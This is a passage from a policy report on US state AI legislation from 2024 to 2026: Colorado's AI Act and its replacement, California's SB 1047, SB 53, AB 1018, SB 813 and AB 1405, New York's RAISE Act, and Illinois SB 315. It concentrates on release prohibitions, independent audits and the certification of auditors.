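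The Comptroller's review showed that at least some of the silence was probably non-compliance, which the student survey could not establish. Nobody has shown whether the law made hiring fairer.

### Colorado passes a broader law, then replaces it

The Colorado AI Act, passed in May 2024, went much further than New York City had. It covered decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal and government services. It would have required both developers and users of "high-risk" systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome for protected groups. Users would also have had to run a risk-management programme, complete regular impact assessments, tell people when the software was a substantial factor in a decision, and let them appeal. The attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation.

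The Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, EPIC and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, broadly supported the act. They also wanted independent audits, which the act did not require. It was wider in scope than New York's law but relied less on outsiders, because an organisation could assess its own system.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with open reservations and expected legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to revise it in the spring of 2025, but consumer groups and industry could not agree on a text. At a special session that August, lawmakers considered making developers and users jointly liable for violations, which consumer and labour groups supported and business associations opposed. Lawmakers again failed to agree and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's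 company xAI sued to block the act, alleging that it violated the constitutional right to free speech.

On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to start, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and the original never took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the 2024 act, among the sponsors of the new bill, which had broad support from both parties.

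The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the law now covers transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. None of these requires a system to be tested before use. People gain some rights, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, 2026). They must receive notice before the software helps to decide their case. If the result goes against them, they must get a plain explanation within 30 days, and they can correct wrong data and request a meaningful review by a person. They cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

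The law applies to software that "materially influences" a decision. While drafting the detailed rules, the attorney general's office asked for views on a low and a high threshold for material influence. The choice could matter as much as the definition did in New York City, where employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) called for a narrower test. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, since the attorney general had offered only an unenforceable assurance that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

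The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline for companies to comply.

### California's AB 1018

The California bill came closer to what the ethics groups wanted. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had been trying for three years to pass a law on automated decisions when her bill, AB 1018, reached the state Senate in 2025. It would require organisations to tell people when software helps make an important decision about them, and give people a right to have mistakes corrected within 30 days. Developers would have to assess their systems and test them for bias. Using an unassessed system for such decisions could lead to fines of up to $25,000 per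 violation.

The bill would also require developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they complied with it, give those auditors the information they reasonably needed, and publish a summary free of charge. Auditing compliance with a public law is a stricter test than auditing compliance with a company's own promises. Late amendments in 2025 postponed the audits to 2030 and exempted generative AI models.

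LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, a report by the news organisation CalMatters, describes the dispute that followed. The advocacy group TechEquity sponsored the bill, and the California Nurses Association, the Service Employees International Union and Consumer Reports supported it. More than 70 organisations opposed it, including hospitals, the health company Kaiser Permanente, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and OpenAI. The hospitals and Kaiser Permanente argued that it would harm patient care, raise costs and force developers to hire outside auditors. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity said she had seen more lobbyists trying to defeat this bill in the Senate in its final week than any other AI bill.

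The bill's cost was also in dispute. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year, and warned that courts might have to stop using software to assess defendants before trial. Legislative staff put the possible cost to courts and to state and local agencies in the hundreds of millions. Yet a report by the California Department of Technology had found that no state agency used any high-risk automated system, which would suggest that the bill would cost those agencies little. The report did not cover courts or local agencies, which could partly explain the difference. But CalMatters cited evidence that state agencies had used such systems, so legislators were debating the cost of checking software without a reliable list of the software in use.

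In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan held the bill over to 2026 to allow more talks with its opponents and Governor Gavin Newsom. It was still pending on the Senate floor on 1 July 2026, according to the California committee. The legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, and any bill that had not passed by then would have to start again. Some Californians will get new protections regardless, because the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. The regulations apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers.

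### Why frontier bills had an easier path

California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026, while Colorado was repealing its act and AB 1018 was waiting for a vote. One reason is that the main duties in the frontier laws fall on a few very large developers, while laws on automated decisions apply to hospitals, banks, landlords and schools in every legislator's district. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the Colorado act. Governments also use this software, so a bill to check it would add to their own costs.

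The scope of these checks is also harder to define. Officials can measure the computing power used to train a model, but to know whether hiring software "materially influenced" a decision, they have to know how a particular manager used it. The checks can also produce evidence against the company that pays for them. An employer that audits its hiring software may document discrimination against thousands of real applicants, whereas a frontier developer's published plans concern disasters that have mostly not happened.

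National politics made things worse for the bills on discrimination. In December 2025 President Trump singled out the Colorado act in an executive order, arguing that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for protected groups. Frontier safety, by contrast, had conservative allies and some support from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the Illinois bill. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has audited algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters it was "disappointing" that AB 1018 was not a priority for people working on AI policy.

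The contrast is smaller for audits than for the laws as a whole. California legislators also removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53, their frontier AI law, before passing it. Local Law 144 passed and remains in force, but it lets employers decide whether it covers them and keep using a tool however badly it scores in its audit.

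## State laws on frontier models: what advocates asked for and what passed

Frontier bills passed state legislatures more easily than bills on hiring and lending software, but they lost much of their content before passing. In 2024 the catastrophic-risk groups asked California for a release prohibition and for outside auditors to check that developers obeyed it. Three states now have laws on frontier models, but none includes the prohibition and only Illinois requires the audit.

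### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that back it and lobby for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. After heavy amendment, the bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions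 for trade secrets and public safety.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; or comparably serious harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

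The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The developer could not have used such a model itself either, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. The prohibition would therefore have covered a company that used a dangerous model internally before releasing it.

From January 2026 each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. In 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed starting the audits in 2028, but later amendments made the start date earlier. The auditor would have checked compliance with all the duties above, including the prohibition. That would have meant judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether it had released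 something it should have held back, which is much harder than checking whether a company kept its own promises.

SB 1047 did not require official approval before a model's release, so it was not a licensing bill. Under the final text, developers had to send the state a statement of compliance within 30 days after release, though some summaries incorrectly place the deadline before release.

### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

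Lawmakers twice changed how sure a developer had to be. An early draft in the California Legislature let a developer claim an exemption before training if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. An amendment required the developer to provide "reasonable assurance" instead. The exemption was later removed, but "reasonable assurance" remained the standard for a developer's protocol and tests until August 2024, when Wiener replaced it throughout the bill with "reasonable care".

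In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nathan Calvin defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The final bill listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

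Roughly, reasonable assurance concerns the evidence about the model, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose a company runs every test that its competitors run, and the results neither show nor rule out that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The company would struggle to claim reasonable assurance without better evidence, but it might well have taken reasonable care, since a careful company could have done no more. Comparison with other companies also makes an average developer look careful if the whole industry tests badly, although the bill said that none of these considerations was conclusive.

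The change had less effect on the ban on releasing a model, which depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. A company could have taken every sensible precaution and still been barred from releasing its model.

Opponents often described the earlier standard as much stricter than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) collected claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called such confidence "virtually impossible". The bill at the time stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models, though anyone who spent less than the bill's thresholds had no duties as a developer. The start-up investor Y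 Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The draft did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly stating something false, so a mistaken prediction would not have qualified, and Wiener removed that penalty too.

Brookings thinks the misdescriptions probably helped to get reasonable assurance dropped, and that its replacement, reasonable care, was less rigorous about safety but gave more legal certainty because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. This seems right, but the critics could have made a better argument. The tests of the time could rule out so little that nobody could say how much testing would amount to reasonable assurance. Developers would still not have known how much certainty they needed, even after being told that full certainty was not required.

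### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated, supported its aims but objected to the state punishing developers before anything had gone wrong. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that California could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if the model had caused no harm. The company argued that this might make sense in a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still being researched. It added that the officials setting the standards would have no experience of building frontier models and could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. As evidence, it said its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, then found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product.

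Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence. Every developer would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share the liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that a developer, unlike a laptop manufacturer, can do something to stop a customer from using its product to plan an attack, because it can train a model to refuse.

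The argument is persuasive against detailed rules about how to test, but less so against a release prohibition, which forbids a bad result and leaves the methods to the developer. Deterrence also works poorly for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for the damage. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this point, because its own list of exceptions would have let the state step in when a catastrophe was imminent.

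Wiener's August amendments gave the company about half of what it had asked for. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to an existing state agency. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. A developer whose training run cost $100 million would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

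Brookings wrote that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. In the final text, that limit applies to penalties but not to injunctions, which appear separately, so a judge could still have ordered a company not to release a model. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be "high but reachable when truly necessary".

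In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said it was still worried that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred, and that the state's rules for auditors might bring back the prescriptive approach. The company nevertheless concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It also warned against relying on publication alone, because "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Much the same criticism applies to the state laws of the next two years.

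### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

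The first complaint supports covering more models, and the second supports covering fewer uses. Newsom did not discuss the release prohibition or the audit in his message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a law that applied only in California. He wanted any such law to be based on evidence of what AI systems could actually do.

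The second complaint is the familiar argument for regulating applications. That argument is weak for dangers that are present wherever the model is used, such as help with making a pathogen. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

### SB 53 and the duty to publish

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill as well, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He had objected to computing thresholds, but California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. The legislators addressed his worry about smaller models in the preamble, acknowledging that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation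 might then be needed.

The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, the developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing the risks, though it can comply by stating that none were.

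SB 53 drops the requirement to take reasonable care, the release prohibition, and the power to seek an injunction against a dangerous release. In the preamble, legislators observed that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not make this a requirement. An earlier version of the bill included an outside audit, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

The law closely resembles the first half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. Companies write their own protocols, and the state punishes them for failing to publish a protocol, making false statements or breaking the protocol. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours. But the law is weaker than the proposal because it doesn't tie a company's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its protocol, and it gives the state no power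 to intervene when a catastrophe is imminent. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent danger to life must, however, alert the authorities within 24 hours.

SB 53 does improve on its predecessor in one way. Under the amended SB 1047, a company that ignored its own protocol risked a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody is harmed. Campaigners have already accused companies of such breaches.

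### New York signs a release prohibition and repeals it

New York came closest to enacting what advocates had asked for in 2024. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Gounardes compared AI without safety rules to a car with no seatbelts or airbags when he announced that the state Senate had passed the bill (*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

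A draft printed on 3 June 2025, still on the New York State Senate's website, included both parts of what advocates wanted. It barred developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models from deploying one if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million training run.

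The audit requirement was removed nine months before the prohibition, though summaries of the final law often mention the two losses together. The bill's history on the tracking site PolicyRisk shows a new version on 9 June, three days before both houses passed the bill. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reports in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* that late amendments removed the outside audit and the protection for employees who raise concerns. Critics had questioned the audit's cost and effectiveness.

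The prohibition remained in the bill that passed on 12 June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed it first among the differences from California's bill, under the heading of strict liability. That term normally means liability regardless of how careful someone was. It fits in that a good testing programme would not have excused a dangerous release, but it is a little misleading because the developer broke the rule only if the risk was unreasonable.

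Opponents attacked the bill much as others had attacked SB 1047. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance, an industry group, argued that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might cause, and predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York. But under the bill, developers had to consider only a short list of very large harms. The prediction is harder to dismiss, since a company unsure what a court would find unreasonable might well have withheld its models there.

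Governor Kathy Hochul then used a procedure peculiar to New York. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), a governor there can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will later pass agreed changes. Legislators are not legally required to do so, but they always have. Hochul has used the procedure for about one bill in seven. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its whole text, and Bores negotiated a compromise.

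Hochul signed the original act, with its release prohibition, on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendment that repealed it.

The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53 word for word, including the preamble about due care, but New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the developers' expense. Developers need that office's agreement to report on their internal use of models less often than every three months, whereas in California they can set another reasonable schedule themselves.

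One clause bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details, not whether the model is safe.

The table compares the California and New York laws and lists maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, puts New York's cap at $1 million per violation, but the amended text allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

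| Version | Coverage | Release prohibition | Outside audit | Incident deadline | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100m in training cost | Yes, including most internal use | Yearly, on all safety duties | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; only for harm or imminent threat | Audits and penalties from January 2026 |
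| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with over $500m revenue | No | No | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100m training frontier models | Yes | Yearly in the 3 June draft; cut before passage | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m | 90 days after becoming law |
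| RAISE, amended March 2026 | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1m, then $3m | January 2027 |

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, follows California's approach but restores the yearly outside audit, starting in January 2028. In 2024, the California committee suggested that SB 1047's audits also start in 2028.

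The Illinois audit is narrower than the one proposed in California's SB 1047. It will check only whether a developer followed its own framework, whereas the California audit would have checked compliance with duties set by the legislature, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The narrower audit removes much of the uncertainty for developers that worried Anthropic in 2024, when auditors would have had to interpret "reasonable care".

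Even this narrow yearly audit has some value to the public, because it gives an outsider a reason to look inside the company. Under the California and New York laws, the attorney general has to find out somehow that a company has departed from its framework, and most of the evidence is inside the company. How much the outsider finds will depend on who is qualified to do the audit, which two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address.

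### One dangerous model under each law

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $200 million training a model above the computing threshold. Its tests show the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The model refuses most such requests, but the testers can get round its safeguards within an afternoon. A competitor is about to launch, and the managers want to release the model next week. In this example, each version of each law is fully in force.

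SB 1047 could have stopped the release. It would have required the company to run the assessment, keep the results and take reasonable care over the safeguards. The company would have found it hard to argue that the remaining risk was reasonable if its safeguards failed in an afternoon. It also could not easily have defended the release by saying that the science was already in print, because the bill excluded only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Calvin gave the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers as an example of what the bill would still cover. The attorney general could have asked a court to forbid the release. If the company had gone ahead and created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached $20 million.

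But the attorney general would first have had to learn of a violation. The bill did not require companies to send the state their test results before release, and a worrying result was not in itself a reportable incident. The most likely source would have been an employee, which makes the bill's protection for people who reported an unreasonable risk more important than it looks. Without a whistleblower, the prohibition would have depended on companies' lawyers taking it seriously, as many probably would have, given the potential liability.

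The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 could also have stopped the release, for the same reason, but its application would have been easier to dispute. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the earlier text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. A defence lawyer would have argued that a terrorist attack is not the probable consequence of selling a chatbot. The bill had also lost its whistleblower protection by then, so the state was less likely to hear about the tests in time. The 2026 amendment removed both the wording about causes and the prohibition.

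SB 53 cannot stop a company from releasing a model that its own assessment found dangerous. The company must publish a summary of the assessment by launch, though it can redact details that would endanger public safety, and it cannot lawfully claim that the model is harmless. If the company's safety framework rules out releasing such a model without strong safeguards, releasing it without them breaks the law. The fine could be $1 million, which is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion. The company can avoid the fine by changing its framework first. It must publish the new version and a justification, but it has 30 days to do so, and the model could already be on sale by then.

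Publication might still have some effect, because customers, journalists and federal officials would read that the company had found its model could help make a biological weapon. The federal government can act without a state law, as it did with its export control order on Fable 5. A company that expected such a reaction might hold the model back, but SB 53 gives the state no power to make it wait.

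The amended RAISE Act would also let the company go ahead once it had filed its disclosure statement and paid its fees. The fine for a repeated violation is higher, and the New York office would learn of an attack sooner, but only after it had happened.

The Illinois law could not stop the release either. Months after the launch, an auditor might find that the company had broken a promise not to release such a model. If the company's framework instead let managers weigh the danger against the benefits, and they had done so, the auditor could report that the company had complied.

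## Creating qualified auditors

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but most of those for AI are still being developed. Business groups have cited this gap to argue against requiring audits. Some advocates in California responded by asking the state to decide who is qualified to audit AI, hoping that a requirement to hire such auditors would be easier to pass later.

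### The objection that there was nobody to do the work

By July 2026, California legislators had proposed independent audits in several bills but had not enacted any audit requirement. A list of these attempts published that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included SB 53, AB 1018, a bill on bias in health care (SB 503) and a bill on companion chatbots (SB 243). Amendments removed the audits from both SB 503 and SB 243. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on children's chatbots, an earlier version of which had also included audits. Two newer chatbot bills, still under discussion that July, would require the attorney general to write professional standards for the auditors.

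To explain this record, the committee quoted a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations. The associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits, no rules for auditors' professional conduct and too few resources for such complex work. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, protect trade secrets and face legal consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that there was enough interest in auditing, and that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors.

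This was a generous reading, because the associations had written the letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and give them rules of conduct. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made the companion argument in its letter on the other auditor bill, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Before legislators built a system for recognising auditors, BSA wanted them to decide which uses of AI need an audit. Legislators who accepted both arguments could never start, because requiring audits and recognising auditors would each have to wait for the other. But the associations did have a point about the original AB 1405, which included little about how an auditor should work.

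The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), a briefing on that original version, answered that AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City's Local Law 144 had given them customers. Demand can evidently create a supply of auditors, but it does not ensure that they are good, as the New York audit based on randomly generated scores showed. Calculating selection rates from an employer's records is also much easier than finding out whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen.

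### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsored SB 813. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, helped come up with the idea. Companies could volunteer to have a private body certify their products to a higher standard than the industry's usual one, and in return they would get some protection from lawsuits.

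The first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, from March 2025, called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organisations". To become one, an applicant would send the attorney general a plan for testing AI products and reducing their risks. The attorney general could approve or refuse the applicant but not alter the plan. An approved body could then certify models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally.

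The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the danger with a hypothetical case in which a developer has its self-driving software certified and sells it to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either firm. The committee also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Fathom had an interest in the scheme because it hoped to become a certifier, and it told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify.

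Consumer and technology-policy groups opposed the shield. TechEquity Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wrote that developers make products safe partly to avoid paying for injuries, and would have less reason to do so once certified. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had followed a certifier's good standards, and that injured people should not lose their case because a certifier's standards were poor.

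The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill too, even though it would have protected many of their members. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. Both groups objected that industry would have too little say in the certifying bodies.

As a concession, McNerney replaced the complete defence in April 2025 with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption covered only developers, so the fleet company in the committee's example would have lost its protection. By January 2026 he had removed the presumption as well.

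The shield would have given companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, since protection from lawsuits is worth more to them than a badge. But it was a bad exchange for the public, who would have given up a remedy that works after any injury for a check that works only if the certifier can find the danger beforehand. The tests were too unreliable for certifiers to do that consistently.

### The standards commission that disappeared

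McNerney's January 2026 version put a new state commission in charge of choosing the private bodies, now called independent verification organisations. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. In June he expanded the commission's job to include writing two sets of standards. Minimum compliance standards would cover what state law already required. Advanced safety standards would cover products that went well beyond the law, and the verification organisations would specialise in applying them.

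The bill would have let the governor choose most of the commission's seven members. Encode said it would support the bill if the legislature could appoint a meaningful share of them. McNerney agreed to give one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it. The Chamber argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field using AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding in practice, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. The second objection was stronger, because companies need to know whether they have to obey a standard. The commission could fill gaps in its expertise by calling on outside specialists, and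 the bill required it to convene working groups.

TechNet opposed the bill outright. It pointed to an Ohio bill and a Connecticut pilot programme, and predicted that companies would face several incompatible definitions of best practice. It preferred that California rely on national and international standards bodies.

McNerney's amendments of 24 August removed the commission, along with the appointments Encode had won, and the two sets of standards. BSA welcomed the removal of the commission and standards the next day but still opposed the bill. SB 813 as enacted gives the remaining work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. Some descriptions of the law are out of date, including a summary on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy that still mentioned the commission six days after Newsom signed the law.

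| Version of SB 813 | Who recognises the private bodies | Who sets the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Each body, in its own plan | Certificate is a complete defence unless the harm was intentional |
| April 2025 amendments | Attorney general | Each body, within minimum rules from the attorney general | Court presumes the developer took due care until evidence shows otherwise |
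| January 2026 | New state commission | Each body, in its own plan | No presumption |
| June 2026, with July amendments | New state commission | The commission, in two tiers | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No state standards; working groups help to identify existing ones | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### What Newsom signed

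Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed both, according to MLex (2026), although OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement.

Under SB 813, auditors can apply for official recognition as independent verification organisations, but they don't have to. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet, and when it will suspend or remove a recognised organisation. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no deadline for the agency to recognise any auditor.

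The law states explicitly that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that could affect its independence, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

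AB 1405 is stricter but narrower. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The bill's text, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit under, which standards they apply and the grounds for believing their methods work. They must keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem.

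Registration does not test an auditor's competence. An auditor must assign people who have the skills for the job, but it does not have to pass an exam or show a record of similar work, and the agency must state publicly that it endorses nobody on the list. BSA complained that SB 813 does not test competence either, since the bill sets no minimum experience and does not require accreditation. BSA was right about this, but it preferred impact assessments that companies do themselves, which would need no outside auditor.

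The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees from 50 registered auditors had to cover all of that, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme, and the agency could charge less.

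Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She added that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined set of expectations to audit against. The legislature had deleted the part of SB 813 that would have produced such expectations.

### What an audit is worth in court

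One clause in SB 813 may give companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor has examined it under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice about a medicine, and the patient sues the developer. Under the March 2025 bill, a certificate would have ended the case. Under the April version, the patient would first have had to produce evidence that the developer was careless. Under the enacted law, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the patient's lawyer can reply that the auditor never tested medical questions. The Consumer Attorneys of California had said courts could already do something close to this without the law.

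BSA worries that the clause will make audits compulsory in practice, because a company that skipped one might have to explain to a jury why its competitors had paid for theirs. It wanted the law to state that a missing audit could not by itself prove negligence. BSA also pointed out that nobody knows which standards will count, because the law does not specify who formally "identifies" a standard or how. Campaigners might welcome pressure on companies to get audits, but the uncertainty helps nobody, since a developer could pay for an audit and then learn in court that its auditor had used the wrong standard.

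### What auditors would need to see

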